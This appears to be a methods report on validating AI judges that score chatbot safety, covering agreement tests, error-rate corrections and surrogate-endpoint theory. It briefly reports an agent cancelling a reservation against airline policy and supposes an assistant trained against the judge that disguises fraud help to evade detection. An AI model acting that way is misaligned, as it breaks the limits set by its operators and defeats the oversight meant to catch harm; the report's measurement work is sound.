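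When harm is rare, the basic version can pass a judge that misses every unsafe case. Suppose three investigators correctly label 100 conversations, of which two are unsafe. A judge that calls everything safe ties with each investigator on 98 conversations and loses on two, so the difference between ρ_H and ρ_J is 0.02. If ε is 0.1, the t-statistic is about −5.7, and the judge wins against all three investigators. An evaluator of a rare harm should use Calderon and colleagues' modification for unbalanced labels and a sample that contains far more unsafe cases.

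#### AltRA-Test

The 2025 test was designed for data in which the same people label every item, and large labeling projects seldom work that way. In November 2026, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, published a replacement that drops this requirement. All three authors of the earlier test are among them. The new test measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters and missing labels:

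α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It compares a panel made up only of people with one in which the judge has taken a person's place:

1. From the N labeled items, draw N at random, allowing repeats.
2. For each item drawn, pick k of its human labels, usually three.
3. Make a copy of this panel and replace one randomly chosen human label per item with the judge's label.
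4. Calculate alpha for the human panel (R_H) and the mixed panel (R_M).
5. Calculate the margin, ε = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R_H).
6. Repeat several hundred times. The judge passes if the fifth percentile of R_M − R_H + ε is above zero.

The hypotheses are

H₀: R_M + ε ≤ R_H

H₁: R_M + ε > R_H

The constant c is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that the evaluator will accept, with a default of 0.1. The factor k_c / k adjusts for panel size, because replacing one label out of ten changes agreement less than replacing one out of three. Omar and colleagues calibrated the default with panels of three, so k_c is 3. If three investigators have an alpha of 0.6, the margin is 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04. If their alpha is 0.2, the margin doubles to 0.08, so poor human labels make the test easier to pass. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend requiring a minimum level of human agreement before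 running the test.

The judge that calls everything safe does much worse on this test. With three perfect investigators, the human panel's alpha is 1 and the margin is zero. Replacing one investigator with that judge cuts alpha to about 0.5.

To choose c, Omar and colleagues simulated raters and judges whose true error rates they knew. At the default value of c, judges passed less than 5% of the time if they made more errors than the simulated raters. Judges that made fewer errors passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200.

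They then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a default prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. When each judge could use the best of up to five prompting techniques, the number of passes rose to 95, or 47%. Some of the 24 extra passes may be luck, since a judge that takes the same test several times has more chances to pass.

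Results depended heavily on the task. Every text judge passed on one dataset of reviews, but no judge passed on any of four others, including one on hate speech. On a dataset about loneliness, agreement among people was 0.90, but replacing one of them with a model cut it to 0.61 at best. A judge's success on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will pass on another.

Among judges that passed with 300 items, the median number needed was 111. Omar and colleagues say that about 100 items are often enough, but in their simulations, tasks with yes-or-no labels or few labels per item needed more. Most safety endpoints have both features. The best check of the test itself used a set of images with known correct labels. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

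One of the datasets, DICES-350, covers the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed the test when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters. They then ran it separately for 13 groups of raters, defined by age, education, gender and race, and only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three models failed in the Latinx group. Such differences between groups may be small for help with fraud, where a detailed rubric settles most cases, but they could be large for an endpoint such as demeaning language.

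#### What a pass leaves open

Neither test can detect errors that the judge shares with the human raters, which Omar and colleagues describe as a limit of any test that relies on human labels. When they simulated a bias shared by the judge and the raters, worse judges still passed less than 5% of the time. That is reassuring about how the judge compares with the raters, but both could still be wrong in the same way. Evaluators need items with independently known labels, such as messages from real fraud cases, to find these shared errors.

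Both tests also treat a miss and a false alarm as equal disagreements. They compare the judge with one typical rater, but the fraud judge will be the only scorer of an endpoint that two investigators and a tiebreaker would otherwise settle. EMA raised the same point about AIM-NASH, which in practice replaced a panel.

For the fraud judge, then, the minimums for sensitivity and specificity should decide whether it passes. The human comparison is still useful because it shows whether those minimums are realistic. If a typical investigator, working alone, catches only 80% of the conversations that the full panel finally labels unsafe, the sensitivity floor should still stay above 0.80, even though the judge would then have to beat an expert, because the developer can tolerate no more missed fraud than before. It would be better to make the rubric clearer, or to conclude that nobody can yet score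 this endpoint well enough for this decision.

### High agreement, missed harm

Three 2026 studies report agreement figures that would look acceptable in a summary, even though their judges missed much of the harm or disagreed about it.

In Reynolds's pilot, a small open model judged whether each of 54 outputs posed a safety risk. It agreed with the reference labels 72.2% of the time, less than the 79.6% that a judge would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Kappa was 0.14, and the judge identified none of the 11 outputs that Reynolds had labeled as risky, even though its prompt described the expected behavior for each item.

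Reynolds then repeated the exercise with two other judge models. The better one agreed with the labels on task success 77.8% of the time, clearly above the 66.7% that a constant answer would get. But it never used the label "partial success", which applied to 11 outputs, so it scored well by treating a three-way question as a two-way one. The pilot is tiny, Reynolds wrote the items and assigned all the labels, and the judges were far weaker than the best current models, so the percentages are weak evidence about judges in general. Still, comparing a judge with a constant answer takes almost no work, and any evaluator can report the comparison next to the judge's score.

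*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports a larger test, in which AI agents handled 2,160 simulated airline and retail customer requests from a benchmark called tau2-bench, and a language model passed or failed each transcript. When this judge scored the same transcript twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. It agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, only 56.2% of the time. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed.

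In one episode, the agent canceled a reservation at a customer's request, although the airline's policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the episode. Two people, one of them Im, labeled 120 episodes without seeing any automated verdict and confirmed 11 forbidden database changes like this one. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the setup. Giving the judge the policy document or the full transcript did not help.

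Eleven cases are enough to reject a judge, though far too few to qualify one. Even if the judge caught one of the 11, its sensitivity to forbidden changes is below about 36% at 95% confidence, assuming the cases are independent. So it can be useful to try a judge on even a handful of confirmed unsafe cases before paying for a full labeled set.

A judge that used the strongest model in the study still passed six of the 11. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes. That version would have met a floor set on sensitivity alone. A simple program with no language model also caught all 11 by checking whether the agent had changed the database in a task that called for no change, but it was given in advance the list of tasks that called for one. None of the four automated evaluators did better on the broader question of policy compliance than a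 rule that always answered "compliant". Im and the second annotator also found that question hard, with a kappa of only 0.31 between them after they had met to align their criteria.

Agreement among several judges can mislead in a similar way. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score 3,000 chatbot messages from conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. For consistency of tone, the three judges had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, the highest alpha of any measure. But the intraclass correlation was only 0.28, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between messages rather than from noise or differences between judges.

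Keeman and Keeman attribute the gap to nearly every message scoring 4 or 5 out of 5, which kept the judges' scores close together whether or not they could tell good messages from bad. That can't be the whole explanation, because alpha also corrects for chance and usually falls when scores bunch together. Alpha and the intraclass correlation also treat the distance between scores differently. Whatever the cause, with a floor of 0.8 on alpha, the judges would have qualified for scoring tone but not for scoring how well a message handled a crisis, where alpha was 0.77 but the intraclass correlation was 0.63, much higher than for tone.

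Even on crisis handling, the judges disagreed about how often messages failed. The Google model flagged 9.7% of the relevant messages as failures, and the Anthropic model flagged 30.8%. Averaging their scores, a common remedy for unreliable judges, would mix the more lenient judge's possible misses into the result. These figures measure agreement among models, so they don't show which judge was right. For that, Keeman and Keeman rely on one psychologist, who helped design the scoring system. Their company also publishes its own judge as an alternative to the three it criticizes.

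### Floors for preference judges

The simplest measure of a preference judge is how often it picks the output that people prefer, since sensitivity and specificity don't apply. Guessing gives 50%, and the most that a judge can reasonably achieve is often well below 100% because people disagree.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the human preference in 60% of 92 pairs. Another researcher would match it in an estimated 77%. If the pairs are independent, the lower confidence bound for the model is about 51%, so it barely clears a floor set at chance. It would fail a floor set 10 points below the estimated human rate. Every other model tested scored within the range expected from guessing.

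Baig and colleagues' estimate of 77% human agreement depends on how they chose the pairs. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. At first, researchers who had not discussed a proposal together agreed on which one was better only 53% of the time. Among judgments that a researcher still held with strong confidence after discussion, agreement rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which gave the 77% estimate. A relative floor is fair only if the judge and the people compare the same pairs. In practice, a judge that met the floor on these clear-cut pairs would also have to choose between closer ones, on which even experts agree only slightly more often than chance.

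The estimate may also be too low. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form considered opinions. Before the discussions began, the researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. More time might have increased the agreement among them and widened the gap between them and the models.

The floor should also limit how often a judge's choice may change with the order of the two proposals, rather than only averaging the results from both orders, because reversing the order changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Fable 5 scored 48% when it used little reasoning and 60% at its highest setting, so a pass at the highest setting would not cover a lower one.

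The weakest model in the test matched the human preference in about 41% of pairs. With 92 pairs, random guessing usually scores between 40% and 60%, so a result below 50% needn't mean that a model tends to pick worse proposals. Judging research also differs from judging harm, and a preference judge may be much better at telling which of two replies gives a fraudster more help.

Evaluators need more paired conversations when a preference judge is less accurate. Suppose the new version of the chat assistant is truly safer than the old one in 70% of pairs, and the judge is equally likely to be wrong whichever version is safer. A judge that is right 77% of the time will prefer the new version in about 61% of pairs, while one that is right 60% of the time will prefer it in only 54%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing these results from an even split, the evaluators would need about 170 pairs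 with the first judge and about 1,200 with the second.

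## From judge labels to an estimate of the endpoint

Suppose the evaluators plan to correct for the fraud judge's errors afterward, so they set modest floors of 0.80 for sensitivity and 0.85 for specificity. The judge meets both, with a sensitivity of 0.90 measured on 100 unsafe conversations and a specificity of 0.95 measured on 100 safe ones. But when 2% of conversations are unsafe, it flags 6.7%, so the uncorrected estimate of the endpoint is more than three times the true value. Even with a specificity of 0.99, the judge would flag 2.8%.

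The raw rate is too high here because false alarms far outnumber misses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. With this judge, the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below one in three and too low when it is above that. An evaluator therefore can't treat the raw rate as a cautious upper limit without already knowing roughly what the true rate is.

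### Correcting the flagged rate

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It starts from the two ways in which a conversation can be flagged. If π is the true unsafe rate, the flagged rate p is

p = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain π gives

p = π × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

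and solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the fraud judge, this is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.017 / 0.85, which is 2%.

Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe conversations equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator, so the correction is least reliable for weak judges, even though their labels need the most correction.

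The correction is exact only if the evaluators know the judge's true sensitivity and specificity, and they have only estimates. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + π² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of conversations the judge scores, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe conversations that people labeled to check the judge. With 1,000 scored conversations and 100 labeled ones of each kind, the 95% interval is 2% plus or minus 5.3 percentage points, which becomes 0 to 7.3% because a rate can't be negative. The assistant might never help with fraud, or it might do so more than three times as often as the 2% limit for release allows. The estimate is too imprecise to show whether the assistant meets the limit, and the evaluators will need a rule for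 what to report in that situation.

Nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity. A judge that passes 95 of 100 safe conversations could have a true specificity from about 89% to 98%. If its true specificity were 93.3%, false alarms alone would account for the whole 6.7%. Scoring more conversations with the judge can't resolve this uncertainty. The table shows this for a judge whose sensitivity the evaluators estimated from 100 unsafe cases.

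| Conversations the judge scores | Safe conversations people label | 95% interval around 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | ± 5.3 points |
| 10,000 | 100 | ± 5.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | ± 1.7 points |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | ± 0.9 points |

Sensitivity contributes less than a thousandth of the variance in the first row. This conflicts with the agreement floor, because evaluators need many unsafe cases to show that a judge rarely misses fraud but mostly safe ones to estimate a 2% rate. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot set and then dividing the remaining labels between safe and unsafe cases according to the errors it reveals. For the fraud judge, minimizing the variance requires about 36 safe labels for every unsafe one.

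The investigators could instead ignore the judge and label 200 conversations chosen at random. They would expect to find four unsafe ones, which would give an interval of about 0.5% to 5%. That is narrower than the corrected judge's interval with 200 labels. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which a corrected judge does better than the same number of human labels alone. At a true rate of 2%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 98%. The conditions are easiest to meet when the true rate is near 50%. Even there, none of seven judges met them on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, although GPT-4.1-mini met them on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

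### Using both kinds of label

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. If the investigators label a random sample of the conversations being scored, those labels are also direct evidence about the endpoint, and the correction wastes that evidence.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, subtracts the judge's average error in a human-labeled sample from the judge's overall flag rate. Suppose the judge flags 6.7% of 10,000 conversations. In a separate random sample of 1,000, it flags 7.5% and people label 2.4% unsafe. The judge overstated the rate in that sample by 5.1 percentage points, so the PPI estimate is 6.7% − 5.1% = 1.6%.

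A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels instead:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate elsewhere − judge's rate in the sample)

The judge flagged 7.5% of the sample and 6.7% of the other conversations, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly more fraud than usual. PPI++ therefore lowers the human figure of 2.4%, and λ controls by how much. Setting λ to 1 gives PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves the human figure unchanged. The evaluators choose the λ that minimizes the variance of the estimate, here about 0.24, which gives 2.4 + 0.24 × (6.7 − 7.5), or 2.2%.

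Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that for yes-or-no labels a well-tuned PPI++ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. Their result applies when people label a purely random sample. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses an older idea from research on missing data that lets evaluators choose which conversations to label. The judge scores everything in the first stage, and people label a subset in the second. The estimate is

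(1/N) × [sum of predictions for all N conversations + sum over labeled ones of (human label − prediction) / chance of selection]

The prediction is the probability that a conversation is unsafe, given the judge's label. The estimator is doubly robust, meaning it remains valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. In most missing-data problems, researchers have to guess why data are missing. Here the evaluators set the selection probabilities themselves, so a bad judge widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate.

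The freedom to choose matters a lot when harm is rare. The table applies these formulas to the fraud example, with 1,000 human labels, another 10,000 conversations that only the judge scores, and a sensitivity of 0.90.

| Method | 95% interval, specificity 0.95 | 95% interval, specificity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 0.87 points | ± 0.87 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ± 1.70 | ± 0.83 |
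| PPI | ± 1.45 | ± 0.74 |
| PPI++ | ± 0.77 | ± 0.60 |
| Two-stage, with more labels for flagged conversations | ± 0.47 | ± 0.41 |

With the weaker judge, two of the standard corrections do worse than ignoring its scores. The tuning in PPI++ prevents this but improves only a little on using human labels alone. Using the judge to choose which conversations people label gives a large gain. In the last row, the investigators label about 400 of the 737 conversations that the weaker judge flagged and 600 of the 10,263 that it passed. They would need about 3,400 labels on randomly chosen conversations to get an equally precise estimate.

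This design is weakest on the conversations that the judge passed. The investigators should expect only one or two misses among the 600 they read, and each miss moves the estimate by 0.16 points. If they find none, the usual interval will be too narrow. An exact method for small counts is safer.

Kim also shows how many labels people must supply. Let n* be the number of random human labels that would give the desired precision without a judge, and R² the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Reaching the same precision with a judge takes at least n* × (1 − R²) random human labels, however many conversations the judge scores. In Kim's example, n* is 200 and R² is 0.70, so the minimum is 60. With 2,000 judge scores, 65 human labels are enough.

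R² for the fraud judge is only about 0.23 at a 2% unsafe rate, so 11,000 judge scores reduce the number of human labels needed from 1,000 to 790. On the balanced set used to test the agreement floor, the same judge has an R² of 0.72. An evaluator who used that figure would plan for about 295 labels, which is far too few. Kim's formula takes R² from a pilot study, so the pilot needs roughly the same share of unsafe conversations as the real test.

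PPI has a similar requirement. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased when the labeled sample and the scored conversations have different true rates, whereas Rogan-Gladen remains valid as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. So an evaluator whose only labels come from a balanced set should use Rogan-Gladen and accept the wider interval. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) saves labels in another way, by combining a few expert labels with limits, assumed in advance, on how often the judge errs. Those limits would have to be tight. If the evaluators knew only that the fraud judge's specificity lay between 0.94 and 0.96, a flagged rate of 6.7% would be consistent with true rates from 0.8% to 3.1%.

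Very rare harms take many labels to measure with any of these methods. The number of labels needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate, as *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out. Estimating a 2% rate to within a quarter of its value takes about 3,000 labels on randomly sampled outputs, and a 0.1% rate takes about 61,000. Even if 2,000 outputs contain no failures, the true rate could still be 0.15%. ALE measures a failure under conditions that make it common, then extrapolates to conditions where it is rare. But it estimates how often a model fails on a given prompt, while the fraud endpoint averages over many different conversations.

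### When the judge errs differently on two systems

Developers often care less about the exact rate than about whether a new version is safer. The judge's errors cancel out in that comparison only if the judge makes the same errors on both versions.

Suppose the old and new versions of the assistant both help with fraud in 2% of conversations. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 on the old version and 0.97 on the new one. It flags 6.7% of the old version's conversations and 4.7% of the new version's, so the developer announces an improvement of two percentage points when the true rate hasn't changed. A minor change in how the assistant refuses could cause the difference in specificity. If the old version explained at length how a scam works before declining to help, and the new version declines in one sentence, the judge will have fewer chances to mistake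 a refusal for help.

Correcting both figures with the old version's error rates makes the mistake worse. The old version's estimate is 2.0%, which is correct. The new version's is (0.0474 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or −0.3%, so the false improvement grows from 2.0 points to 2.3. Most people would report the negative estimate as zero.

Equal accuracy on the two systems isn't enough to prevent this. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a critique of how researchers compare attacks on AI models, gives an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On average, the judge reports success rates of 60% and 46%. These figures imply that it catches 90% of successful attacks on one system with a 30% false-alarm rate, and 76% on the other with a 16% rate. The paper also collects cases from real evaluations. One research team noticed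 that its judges often labeled a distinctive safe behavior of Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. Some attacks also make a model produce confused text that common judges count as a success, so an attack can look more effective because it triggers more false alarms.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how wrong a comparison of two models can be. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered math and biology questions from a benchmark with known answers, and language models judged whether each answer was correct. The results below are for Mistral Large, one of the two judges, and give Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

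| Method | Math | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge labels | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set of error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

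In biology, the better model appears to be 33 points worse, and the interval excludes the true difference. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ gives the right direction but overstates the difference, and no formula can make up for a judge this poor.

Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for each system and the difference in J, with intervals, before sharing error rates between systems. This check can reveal a problem, but passing it gives only weak assurance that sharing is safe. Math passed the check because the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still gave a wrong answer with high apparent confidence. Labeling a random or suitably weighted sample from each version is safer. With the two-stage design above and 1,000 labels per version, the interval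 for the difference between versions would be about ±0.7 percentage points, narrow enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1% in most cases.

#### Findings that changed with the scorer

There is good evidence that this problem affects published safety findings. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds (programs that wrap a model and organize its work). One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a request into parts, answers each in a separate model call, and combines the answers. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by searching for keywords. Gringras later scored the same kind of responses with a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, as the original plan had specified. Over 11,622 responses, the kappa between the two scorers was only 0.35.

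| Exploratory finding | Keyword scorer | Judge | Gringras's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in over-refusal under map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points | Consistent |
| "Agreement collapse" (exact three-way agreement) | −28.6 points | 0.0 points | Reversed |
| DeepSeek "boundary softening" | −14.2 points | +3.6 points | Reversed |
| Information leakage in sub-calls | 39.3% | 4.4% | Mostly a scoring artifact |
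| Types of safety behavior | Three distinct types | Distinct on clear-cut requests, concentrated on borderline ones | Refined |

Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five findings, although "vanished" describes the second better than "reversed". Gringras attributes this to keyword scorers mistaking long-winded reasoning for partial compliance. Scaffolds change how much reasoning a response contains, so the scorer's error rate changes with the scaffold being tested, as in the fraud example. The over-refusal finding held under keyword scoring despite the low kappa, so overall agreement between two scorers is a poor guide to which comparisons will hold.

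The evidence that the judge's labels were correct is weaker than the evidence that the choice of scorer mattered. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the first on 94.7% of 3,451 records (kappa 0.86). But no humans rescored the responses, and the two models could make the same mistakes. Opus was also one of the models being tested.

Gringras found a related problem when asking the same questions in two formats. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, GPT-5.2 had the highest rate of independent answers in multiple-choice form (57%), while Opus 4.6 had the highest in open-ended form (75%). A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge scored the open-ended ones, so we can't tell how much of the change in ranking came from the scoring rather than the models.

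### What surrogate endpoints add

Drug researchers have studied this problem for decades in trials that use surrogate endpoints, such as tumor size instead of survival. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a surrogate can take the place of the true endpoint in a trial. It should, in words that *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the methods, quotes, "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint". Prentice's central condition is that once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received tells them nothing more about the true outcome. In symbols, with T for the true outcome, Z for the treatment and S for the surrogate,

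T ⊥ Z | S

For a safety judge, the "treatment" is the assistant version, the surrogate is the judge's label, and the true outcome is whether the conversation is unsafe. The condition requires that a flagged conversation be equally likely to be unsafe whichever version produced it, and that the same hold for a passed conversation. It fails in the false-improvement example, where 27% of flags are correct on the old version and 38% on the new one.

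Prentice's condition can also fail when the judge's error rates are the same for both versions. Suppose sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity 0.95 for both, and the new version halves the rate of fraud help, from 2% to 1%. Flags on the new version are correct only 15% of the time, because fewer of its conversations contain fraud help. Prentice's condition requires the chance that a conversation is unsafe given its label to be the same for both versions, while Rogan-Gladen requires the chance of each label given the truth to be the same. An imperfect judge can't satisfy both when the true rate changes. If the evaluators measured how often flags and passes were correct on the old version and applied those percentages to the new one, they would estimate its rate at 1.8% and miss most of the improvement.

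#### Correlation is not enough

A surrogate can track the outcome closely from patient to patient and still mispredict a treatment's effect on that outcome. Friends of Cancer Research pooled more than 20 cancer trials to study circulating tumor DNA, fragments of a tumor's genetic material in the blood. Among patients, falling levels were robustly associated with longer survival. But treatments that lowered the levels more did not reliably extend survival more, at least in the early analyses. Researchers attributed this largely to control-group patients switching to the new drug when their disease progressed. To accept a surrogate, the field generally wants an R² near 0.7 across trials between treatment effects on the surrogate and on the outcome.

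The result can even point in the wrong direction. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* describes this "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is positively associated with the outcome but makes the outcome itself worse. The same can happen with a judge. Suppose a developer trains the assistant to avoid whatever the judge flags, and the new version learns to give help with fraud in less recognizable wording. The true rate rises from 2% to 3%, but the judge's sensitivity falls to 0.60 and its specificity rises to 0.97, so the flagged rate drops from 6.7% to 4.7%. This happens even though, on each version, flagged conversations are still much more likely to be unsafe than the ones the judge passes.

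#### Spotify's test of the idea

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) applies surrogate theory to a similar substitution. Companies run A/B tests, in which they show randomly chosen users one of two versions of a product, and some would like to replace those users with language models. The paper shows that a test run this way can recover the true effect under two conditions. The first is Prentice's condition, which the paper calls surrogacy. The second, comparability, requires the relationship between model predictions and human behavior to be the same in the new test as in the past data used to learn it.

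The researchers tried this on an archive of thousands of headline tests from the website Upworthy. GPT-4o-mini predicted how often a typical reader would click on each headline, and its raw predictions recovered only 39% of the true difference between headlines. The researchers then used real clicks to learn how to convert the predictions into estimates of human behavior. *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, Spotify's plain-language account of the work, reports that a straight-line conversion still missed the human result by 3.8 standard errors. More flexible machine-learning methods came within the margin of sampling error.

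Headlines are close to an ideal case because language models were trained on many of them and each test resembles the last. The two conditions are least plausible where skipping the human test would save the most, and Persson and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify them for a new kind of product change without human data.

A safety judge has an easier task than Spotify's model, GPT-4o-mini, because it reads what the assistant wrote instead of predicting what people will do. But the warning about new treatments applies fully, since every release of the assistant is a new treatment. Safety investigators can respond by labeling a sample of the new version's test conversations before that version reaches customers. Product teams don't have this option, because observing users' reactions requires running the experiment they hoped to avoid.

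Over time, those labels could provide the equivalent of evidence across trials. For each pair of consecutive versions, the developer would record the change as measured by the judge and by people, then check whether the two are correlated across pairs. Five releases give only four such comparisons, too few to estimate an R² with any confidence, so for now the developer has to support the claim with the labels from each new version.

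## When to declare an endpoint not applicable

Evaluators sometimes finish a test with no figure worth reporting for one of its endpoints. They can mark that endpoint "not applicable", which is neither a pass nor a zero, but readers also need to know why. A chat assistant with no payment tool can't send a customer's money to a fraudster, but one that has the tool, and whose payments no judge could score, might be doing so every day. If a results table shows "N/A" for both, readers can't tell which case they are looking at.

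The rules proposed here separate five reasons. They draw on research about judges and on how clinical trials treat missing data.

| Reason | Test | Status | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behavior can't occur | The target system lacks something the behavior requires, and people who try to produce it fail | Not applicable: cannot occur | No claim, until the system changes |
| People don't agree | Independent raters using the rubric fall below a minimum agreement | Not applicable: no reference label | A narrower endpoint |
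| The judge misses its floor | A lower confidence bound for sensitivity or specificity is below the floor | Not applicable: judge below floor | Human scoring or a better judge |
| The judge gives nearly every output the same label | On a mix of known safe and unsafe outputs, it does little better than a constant answer | Not applicable: judge does not discriminate | Repair and revalidate the judge, or human scoring |
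| Too many outputs have no score, or the interval is too wide | Either figure exceeds a preset maximum | Not applicable: too little data | More human labels, or no claim |

Evaluators should run the tests in this order, because they can't check a judge against reference labels that people can't agree on.

### A behavior that cannot occur

Evaluators should say that an outcome "cannot occur" only if the system's design rules it out. If an assistant gives no help with fraud in 2,000 test conversations, they should report a rate of 0% with its upper confidence limit rather than declare the endpoint not applicable.

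Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) explain why *RAG-Safety-Bench*, which tests whether models answer harmful questions when given Wikipedia articles to draw on, omits two categories of harm. It omits privacy leaks because a public encyclopedia should contain no private information, though they note that such leaks may matter for systems that use other documents. It omits specialized advice, such as legal or medical advice, because that category is often poorly defined and depends on context. Only the privacy exclusion follows from the choice of documents. Without the stated reasons, a reader might assume that neither harm was possible.

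### When people do not agree

AltRA-Test swaps the judge into a panel of human raters. Omar and colleagues recommend using it only when Krippendorff's alpha among the human raters is at least 0.2, because the test's margin widens as the raters agree less.

Suppose three people label each item, and we replace one of them with a judge that picks labels at random, in the same proportions as people do. Only one of the three pairs of raters is then all human, so alpha falls to about a third of what it was. The test allows alpha to fall by up to 0.1 × (1 − human alpha).

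| Human alpha | Loss caused by a random judge | Loss the test tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.095 |

When human alpha is 0.05, a judge that never reads the text can pass. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a random judge never passed when human alpha was above 0.1 but began to pass below that. At such low agreement, the labels are already mostly noise, and a pass means only that the judge doesn't make them much worse. Agreement can easily be low in safety data. Human alpha is 0.20 on the chatbot conversations in DICES-350, right at the limit.

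The 0.2 condition determines when the test is worth running, but an alpha of 0.2 is far too low to justify a release decision. If raters call half the items unsafe, that alpha means two of them agree on about 60% of items, compared with 50% by chance.

Alpha, like kappa, falls when harm is rare, even if the raters are good. Two raters with 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity and independent errors would have an alpha of about 0.72 on a balanced set but only 0.23 on a random sample in which 2% of conversations are unsafe. Evaluators should therefore measure human agreement on a sample with many unsafe cases before they conclude that no reference label exists. If agreement is still poor, a narrower definition may help. Raters who can't agree on whether a reply "encourages dishonesty" may agree on whether it urges someone to go ahead with a particular fraud.

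### A judge that misses its floor

If a judge fails on an endpoint that people can label, evaluators can use a better judge or human scoring. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compares judges of five sizes and rejects the two smallest for deployment decisions because they too often gave low or passing scores to transcripts that the largest judge rated high or critical. The next two sizes agreed with the largest judge almost as well as it agreed with itself. Because the reference is the largest judge, the comparison can rule out a smaller judge but can't show that the largest one is right.

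A rejected judge may still be useful in a less demanding role. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using judges mainly for screening and for catching changes between versions, not as the final certifier in high-stakes decisions.

People may not have to score every case. In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose sending a case to a person when automated evaluators disagree. In their example, an imaginary clinic assesses patients before surgery. One language model acts as the anesthetist and lists the risks, others act as specialists and write their own lists, and a judge scores how well the lists match. A low score triggers human review.

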